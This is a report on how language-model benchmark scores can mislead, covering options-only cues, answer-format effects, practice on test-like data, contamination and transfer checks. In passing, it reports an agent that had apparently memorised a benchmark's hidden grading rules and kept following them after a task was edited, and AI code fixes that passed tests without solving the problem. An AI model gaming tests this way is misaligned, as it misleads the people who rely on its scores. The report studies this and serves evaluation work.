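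Options-only tests also miss cues in the question. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers that could predict the answers to several benchmarks from words and short phrases in the prompts. It remained unclear whether language models use the same cues.

### A judges' exam without the questions

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports much stronger options-only results on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and someone who knows the Civil Code will recognise the first as the real legal phrase.

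Ovcharov tried to fix the exam by removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20%, which is below chance. But filtering with Haiku did not stop stronger models from answering from the options. Without seeing the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Raw options-only scores can mislead if a model favours one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently a little above chance, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov calculated that this preference alone would give it a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6's position preferences would give it 25.0%, so the other 26.5 points of its score came from the content of the options.

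The exam and its answers have been public since 2024, so the models might have memorised them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it, since nobody could derive an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but its options-only score on those questions was no better than usual. Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation for the models' success with only the options, given that GPT-5.6 scored about 96% when it also saw the questions. It is hard to say how unusual that success is without results for lawyers who see only the options.

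GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest models in the main August test, scored just 22.8% on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, when shown only the answer options. These options refer to statements in the question (for example, "i and iii"), so they contain no content that a model could recognise.

### Harder options

Adding wrong options lowers the score from random guessing, but it can also add clues to the right answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without that training, the same model scored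 only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so it missed most of the clues. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models did better from MMLU-Pro's options, relative to chance, than other models did from MMLU's.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, instead reused existing options. They took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This mixed each question's options with plausible answers to the others, so ruling out a few helped less. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Scores did not fall when the extra options came from unrelated passages, so the longer list did not cause the drop.

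These results can be consistent with the finding that reasoning models exploit options most, because Eltahir and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Their method also removes mainly the benefit of elimination, and a model can still try each of the 20 options in the question.

### Taking the correct option away

A model that works out the answer for itself should be able to reject the remaining options when that answer is removed. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option to separate reasoning from memorisation. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with "none of the other answers" in 68 medical questions, after a clinician had checked that this was now the correct choice. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%.

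Bedi and colleagues see these drops as a sign of pattern matching, but some models may be reluctant to choose "none of the above". Others choose it too readily. When Raman and colleagues showed reasoning models only the options, the models picked "none of the above" 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time. The models' transcripts suggest they treated the items as trick questions. If "none of the above" is correct on every altered question, a model with that habit will get an inflated score. Raman and colleagues avoided this by substituting "none of the above" for the correct option in one question out of k and for a wrong option in the rest.

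More recent models also choose an option when none is correct. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no option was right. On questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rate was 9% with this instruction and 31% when the prompt mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers. The test therefore also measures how a model interprets its instructions. A model may solve the problem but pick the closest option because it treats the missing answer as a misprint.

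### When free answers score too low

A gap between the two formats can also arise because strict grading makes the free-answer score too low. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a short program that penalises extra digits, so if the key is 3.14, it accepts 3.1 but rejects 3.1416. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, originally required an exact match, so "the entire limb" failed against a key that had an underscore between the words. Turning nine questions into multiple choice cut the failures that had looked like poor reasoning from 168 to 77. Some of this improvement may have come from the options making the questions easier.

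A better method is to have a second model compare the answer with the answer key, as Phan and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well different grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based check, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the key. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A multiple-choice version of the same test reached only 0.26.

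Answers in ordinary language are harder to grade. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that had the answer key still misgraded about 5% to 8% of answers, averaged over right and wrong answers. If grading errors lower the free-answer score by 5 points, E rises by almost 4 points on a four-option test.

Some questions are incomplete without their options. "Which of these is a cause of anaemia?" has many correct answers, and a model that answers "blood loss" will be marked wrong if the answer key lists "iron deficiency". When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer, they removed more than half of their sample. A larger share of the remaining questions came from science and mathematics, so the free-answer score also covered a narrower range of subjects.

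Answer options can also lower scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better on a theory-of-mind test without the options, apparently because they had been looking for reasons to support each one. *ClinEdge* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free answers on six medical cases and seven models. The result differed between formats in 16 of 42 comparisons. The model did better with free answers in ten of these and with multiple choice in six. A small average gap between formats can therefore hide large effects in both directions.

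The format sometimes changes rankings as well. Several models changed places when Chandak and colleagues switched to free-form answers, but the order stayed the same in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested chatbots on current events.

Asking for free-form answers doesn't remove contamination. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares medical questions that a model could reconstruct from memory with those it couldn't. Models scored higher on the ones it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with answer options and 14.5 points without them. Those questions may also be easier, but a remembered answer clearly still helps when there are no options.

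### Running the checks

The evaluator first removes questions that can't be answered without their options, then asks the model to answer the rest without seeing the options and grades its answers against the key. A person should check a sample of the answers marked wrong. Next, the evaluator shows the options and asks for a letter, with reasoning off. If the model's reasoning can't be switched off, a second model can match the original answer to an option or mark it as matching none. This step helps identify correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

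The evaluator gives the model the question and options together in a separate conversation to get the score needed for E. For the options-only run, the evaluator places the correct answer in each position equally often, so a model that ignores the content will average 25% on four-option questions, whichever letter it picks most often. The run with "none of the above" should include questions where that option is wrong, and the prompt should say that it may be right.

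In an invented example, a model gets 270 of 300 four-option questions right with the options and 180 right without them, so E is 0.20. Rechecking the free answers shows that 15 of those marked wrong were correct but worded differently, which lowers E to 0.16. Another 20 questions have more than one defensible answer. The model got all of them right with options and none without, so dropping them leaves 250 and 195 correct answers out of 280 and lowers E to 0.12. The standard error of this final estimate is about 0.02 if the model also got every question it could answer freely right with options.

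On that assumption, the model needed the options to answer 55 questions correctly. Random guessing on the 85 questions it couldn't answer without options would get about 21 right, so guessing doesn't account for about 34 of the 55. The evaluator reads all 55 transcripts and finds that the model tried each option in the question in 24, used relevant facts to rule out the wrong options in 10, and seems to have guessed in the other 21.

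The 24 successes from trying each option support a claim that the model can check solutions someone else proposes, but not that it can solve equations. The 10 successes from ruling out options are useful evidence that the model can choose between known alternatives, such as the drugs a hospital stocks, but weaker evidence that it could have suggested the right drug itself.

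## Separating practice on the test from learning the subject

A model can be good at a type of test question before it sees the test, because its training may have included thousands of similar questions. This practice is the closest equivalent to SAT coaching because it changes the model's weights before the test. As with coaching, a higher score afterwards may reflect greater ability, test-taking skill or the use of tricks.

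### Practice without leaked questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls such practice "training on the test task". Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the text a model first learns from. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores, which can prepare a model for the benchmarks without anyone writing a practice question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination because it doesn't require the test's own questions.

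Sometimes a model learns little more than where to write its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended with "B) 5 m/s" before this training and with the letter B in a box afterwards. Both answers are right, but a grading program that reads only the box marks the first one wrong. On 500 ARC questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with such a program and 9.8 points with one that accepts the answer in either place.

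Over four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points with the more flexible grading program, so 82% of the gain came from format. When language models read the answers instead, that share was 77%. But format explained almost none of the gain for a larger pair with a different training recipe. Lyu also chose the grading programs for these benchmarks, so the 82% can't be used to correct published scores. Grading the saved answers twice, as for chain-of-thought prompts, is still a good first check.

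### Giving every model the same practice

Regrading can't remove everything a model learns from practice, such as how to work through a typical question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose train-before-test, which gives every model the same practice before testing. They compare this with the response to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

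The evaluator first tests each model as it is, then fine-tunes every model on the same set of practice questions, which resemble the test's questions but include none of them. The set must be large enough that more practice would add little, because otherwise a model that began with more practice may keep its advantage. The evaluator then tests the models again and compares the differences between their scores before and after practice.

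Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models, which have had only their initial training. For MMLU, the practice set was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to report training practices of this kind. Because newer models often have more computation behind them, they fitted this equation:

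A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in its initial training, and r is the score from random guessing. Models only guess below the threshold c, and above it their accuracy rises with log C at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

Before the practice, the newer models' lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was close to zero on both, because the older models had gained much more. A more detailed analysis put the remaining lead on GSM8K at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of about 6 points is still possible. The practice also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model by 21.

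Memorised answers were probably not the main cause of newer models' lead on MMLU, because the lead depended on the question format. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, without showing it a lettered list. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they removed the letters. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers would probably have kept some advantage.

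These results compare models at equal training computation, so newer models can still be better. Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the practice. Some newer models also need much less computation to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation.

Equal practice removed the newer models' lead on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test, but reduced it by only 33% on the hardest MATH problems and 19% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models may really be better at the last two, or the practice may have been a poor match for them. Most of the practice questions had four options, for example, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

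### Rankings after equal practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly when every model has had equal practice. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training questions.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

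Fine-tuning might have created this agreement rather than revealed it. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted new text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect something the models already had. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on most tests, so the results are weaker evidence that the method can rank closely matched models.

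The method measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential. This is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but a company that will use the model as it is needs the scores the model gets without extra practice.

### Practice on the test's own questions

The result of train-before-test can depend on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning from each of four sources. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source, so the choice of data could easily determine which model scores higher in a comparison.

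Their alternative uses the test's questions but almost none of its answers. Reinforcement learning first trains the model on one question with a known answer. The model then writes 32 answers to each test question, and the training rewards those that match the most common answer. If 14 of the 32 answers to a question are "12" and no other answer is as common, the training makes "12" more likely, whether or not it is correct.

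Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it trained further in mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model outscored several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it by distillation, using reasoning that a stronger model wrote.

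A small Llama model showed a similar pattern. Its published score on MATH-500 was 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for its further-trained version. After the practice, the two models scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the 0.6% clearly understated how much mathematics the original model could do.

A model that practises on the test's questions might improve only on those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored nearly the same on both halves. Changing which one question was labelled shifted the result by less than a point.

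That labelled question can be essential. On a medical test with four possible diagnoses, a model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, since always giving the same answer guarantees agreement. The method is also unsuitable for programming tasks, because agreement among programs does not reliably show that they are correct.

### What equal scores after practice show

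Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of familiarity with the task. Their results don't fully establish this, because the added practice may teach the subject. Suppose one student has studied algebra for a month and another hasn't. If the second then takes an algebra course and catches up, this doesn't show that the first had learned only how to take the test.

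The content of the practice helps decide between these explanations. Wang and Heckel note that the practice questions for MMLU are mostly about reading comprehension, so they can't have taught much of the general knowledge that MMLU tests. Familiarity with the format is therefore a good explanation for the older models' gains there. The 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, however, probably taught the older models some mathematics. The newer models' 19-point lead may have come partly from learning the same mathematics earlier.

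Wang and Heckel's method supplies only one correct answer, so the base model must already have been able to solve many of the problems. But rewarding the most common answer also makes the model more consistent. This improvement goes beyond familiarity with a format, and it helps anyone who relies on a single answer.

The size of the original gap is also uncertain. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves and limited answers to 3,072 tokens. This limit may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length, which could help explain why the further-trained Llama model scored lower after practice than in its published result.

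The Qwen models may also have seen MATH-500 in their initial training. Testing on a held-out half can't detect this, because both halves would be equally familiar. The reasoning comparisons included only models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't directly establish anything about frontier models, which are trained much more extensively.

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune frontier models, but they can put a few worked examples in the prompt, which is a weaker form of practice, or present the same questions in a second format. If a model's lead appears in only one format, it probably reflects practice with that format.

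### Separating format from subject: a constructed example

An evaluator who can fine-tune the models can vary what they learn from practice. In an invented example, two models answer 500 multiple-choice chemistry questions. Before the test, the evaluator fine-tunes some copies of each model on history questions in the same format, and others on chemistry questions that aren't in the test.

| Practice | Model A | Model B | A's lead (points) |
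|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 60% | 14 |
| History questions | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Other chemistry questions | 77% | 76% | 1 |

Practice on history questions doesn't teach chemistry, so the nine points it removes from A's lead probably came from familiarity with the format. Chemistry practice removes another four points. Model B may have learned some chemistry, or it may have learned which kinds of chemistry questions are typical. Testing both models on different kinds of chemistry problems would help distinguish between these explanations.

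If the models disagree on 100 of the 500 questions, each lead has a standard error of about two points. The final one-point lead could therefore be due to chance. The evaluator should repeat the experiment with more questions before relying on the four-point difference between the two kinds of practice.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises many models' scores, but researchers disagree about what the models gain. In the AISI study's terms, training may add reach, so that models can solve new problems, or only reliability, so that they more consistently solve problems they could already solve.

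Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

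Lucky guesses could contribute to this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the grade-school problems that each model had rarely solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to be conclusive. The pattern also appeared in programming, where luck matters much less.

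By contrast, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested. This is consistent with Wang and Heckel's study, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, though both results concern the same distilled model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, revisited the pass@k experiments and reported that, contrary to the earlier result, reinforcement learning can extend the range of mathematical problems a model can solve. Longer or more varied training might also change the earlier result. When Yue and colleagues had the model write 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether much more training would change this.

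### Gains from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics and must have made it use something it already had.

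Part of this may have been knowledge of how to present an answer. Lyu cites a related result from Shao and colleagues, in which rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box produced about half the gain that rewarding correct answers did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the standard chat format greatly lowers the Qwen base model's score. The starting score was therefore probably too low, and some of the apparent gain may have come from the model getting used to the format.

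Contamination is another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of their text, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards barely improved Llama models, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. In response, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its own training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

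Other explanations involve the training process. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, which may reinforce habits the model already has, such as writing its reasoning as code. Stronger models write fewer wrong answers, so a random reward is less likely to reinforce a mistake.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. They also took two versions of the open model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its initial training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. In one such comparison, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 13.7. Because the training signal was the same, the difference must lie in the models.

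The instructions in the training data also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Training on this data raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to use mathematical skills it already had, and training made some of that behaviour more common.

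The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking that run requires an answer key, so the average is a safer measure of the effect of random rewards. The same caution applies to the results for two versions of OLMo-2, which both scored 3.5% at first and reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The difference suggests that models with equal scores can have very different potential.

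### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Yue and colleagues say that if reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability, a trained model should solve more problems than the original when both have many attempts. Such a result would count against their view. The best evidence would come from new problems that neither model can have memorised and whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing programs that must pass many tests. Evaluators should also check the reasoning behind the successes. The number of attempts matters too, because a model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.3%.

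If the original models keep catching up on such problems, with sound reasoning, even after much longer training, that would be evidence against the view that reinforcement learning adds ability. Gains on MATH-500 alone are not enough to settle the question, because some models may have memorized its problems and random rewards can also raise scores on it.

Whether training has given a model a new capability or only made it more reliable may depend on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 60 steps, all of which must succeed, and training raises the success rate on each step from 80% to 95%. The original model would complete the task about once in 650,000 attempts, and the trained model about once in 22. Training has only made each step more reliable, but for a user who can make a few dozen attempts, the model can now do a task it couldn't do before.

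## Checking whether a gain carries over

A model that has become better at chemistry should do better on chemistry questions it has never seen, on other chemistry tests and on work for real chemists. Most of the gain should disappear elsewhere if the model has instead memorised answers or learned tricks that suit one test. Checking whether a gain carries over, or transfers, is the strongest general test of it because this can expose tricks that nobody thought to look for. Audit tests in schools work the same way.

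An evaluator can check whether a gain carries over by using new questions of the same kind, altered versions of the old ones, other benchmarks or real work. Checks that differ more from the original test can expose more kinds of test-specific gains, but they also change more things at once, which makes a drop in performance harder to explain.

### Memorised questions

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for memorised test questions in four open base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any options and the reference answer.

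Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. One of its copies kept the original's misspelling "examble". But an exact match isn't always evidence of a leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced about 13% to 14% of that test.

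Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The table shows ERNIE's results on three of the benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is its accuracy on the questions it didn't reproduce.

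| Benchmark | Original score | Questions leaked | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86% |

The adjusted scores are probably far too low, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Its accuracy on the other questions may be too high, because it had probably seen those too, even though it didn't write them out. Measuring how good the model is would require questions it can't have seen.

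Agents may also have memorized how a benchmark grades their work. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, though the task description includes none of them. An automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

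A model that knows music could guess suitable vocal ranges, so a match with a hidden rule doesn't prove a leak. Schaeffer and Räuker found better evidence in an earlier study, which Qin and colleagues partly repeated. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

### Fresh questions

The closest check uses new questions with the same subject, format and difficulty as the old ones. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k to mirror GSM8K. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on GSM1k for Phi and Mistral models. Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely cause.

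This reasoning depends on the two sets being equally hard, and asking a language model isn't a reliable way to check. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models rated the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. The best agreement with the real difficulty levels was 0.578, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Having people answer both sets, or running models older than the original test, is safer.

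New questions can also differ from old ones in unintended ways. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used two language models to write new questions with and without cues to the answer, but the questions without cues were also longer.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by writing all the questions at once and publishing a random half. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar split. The researchers trained models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and kept the other 659 out of training, so the leaked and unleaked questions came from the same test.

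It is also worth checking that models don't already know the new questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models had to guess a missing part of each question. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern. Those successes give a baseline for how much a model can guess without memorisation.

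### Old and fresh questions: a constructed example

The following numbers are invented. Two versions of a model answer 500 old questions and 500 fresh ones.

| | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 50% | 50% |
| Later version | 70% | 62% |
| Gain (points) | 20 | 12 |

The earlier version scored the same on both sets, which suggests that they are equally difficult, provided it hadn't memorised any of the old questions. If they are equally difficult, 12 points of the gain carry over and 8 are specific to the old set. The 12 points may not all reflect ability, because familiarity with the question format would help on both sets.

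If the two versions disagree on 150 questions in each set, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is probably real. With only 100 questions in each set and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be about 7.4 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

Unequal difficulty could also produce the difference. Suppose 40% of the fresh questions are too hard for both versions, and the rest are just like the old ones. A model that had memorised nothing would gain 20 points on 60% of the fresh set, or 12 points overall. The extra difficulty would show in the earlier version's score, which would be 30% on the fresh questions instead of 50%.

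### Altered questions

Changing a question so that a remembered answer becomes wrong tests whether a model solves the problem it is given or one it remembers. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

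The models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail, and the scores of two models from different developers fell by similar amounts, as they might if the tasks were harder. A model that finished training before DeepSWE came out would be a useful control. If its score fell by as much, memorization would be an unlikely explanation.

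Even a technical repair can change a task's difficulty a lot. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists how pass rates changed after repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0. On one programming task, the average across agents rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because a fault in the old version had let wrong answers pass.

Evaluators can also keep the same tasks and make the grading stricter. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by creating plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then adding tests to catch them. The top five agents lost an average of 14.56 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank.

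A solution that fails only the new tests was probably wrong all along, so the points it had earned didn't reflect ability. But strict tests can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real software projects may be too strict because their writers had one particular change in mind.

### Other benchmarks of the same ability

A second benchmark can expose tricks that work on every question in the first, even newly written questions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The article presents this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier tasks.

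The drop to zero is weak evidence of test-taking strategy, because the DeepSWE tasks are also longer and harder. A model that can fix small bugs but can't finish a long project would get the same two scores. A score of zero also hides any progress that falls short of solving the easiest task. To check a gain, the evaluator should choose a second benchmark on which both models score well above 0% and well below 100%.

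Sometimes a gain fails to carry over because the model has learned a real but narrow skill. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares coding benchmarks on three characteristics and finds that every pair differs on at least two, even when they share a label. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench both test adding features to programs. FeatBench leaves out tasks that add or delete whole functions, while FeatureBench removes code that the model has to restore, so its solutions are mostly added code.

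A model that improves only on FeatBench may have become better at modifying existing functions. That would help a team that maintains an old program, but it wouldn't support the broader claim that the model is better at adding features. To tell this narrow skill from memorisation, the evaluator can write new tasks that require modifying existing functions, since a real skill should carry over to them.

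### Real work

The check furthest from the benchmark itself is whether people who do the work would accept the results. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none were ready to merge. It estimated that the four passing submissions would take 26 minutes each to fix. People had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

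In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

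Some of the rejected solutions had passed the tests even though they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but didn't meet the project's standards for code quality, which the tests didn't measure. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompts might have solved many of the problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

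A gain in test scores can carry over fully even if acceptance rates stay lower than test scores. For example, if test scores rose from 40% to 60% while acceptance rates rose from 20% to 40%, the whole gain would have carried over. In METR's data, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The test scores therefore fairly clearly overstated how much of the models' work was ready to use, but the evidence that they overstated progress is much weaker.

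### Estimating ability from many scores

Instead of comparing benchmarks one pair at a time, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate the abilities behind many scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis at the University of Oxford, used the results of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. The method, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, assumes that

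score on a task = a₁ × ability 1 + … + a₅ × ability 5 + error

ability = w × log(model size) + individual difference

Here each a is how much the task depends on an ability, and w is how strongly that ability rises with the model's parameter count. Kearns first adjusted the scores for guessing and for the way they level off near 0 and 100%. The error term accounts for quirks of a single task, such as an unusual answer format, so they don't distort the estimates of ability.

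In a simpler version, without the adjustment or model size, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. In the full version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the adjustment and without model size gave nearly the same split, so the adjustment seems to have made most of the difference.

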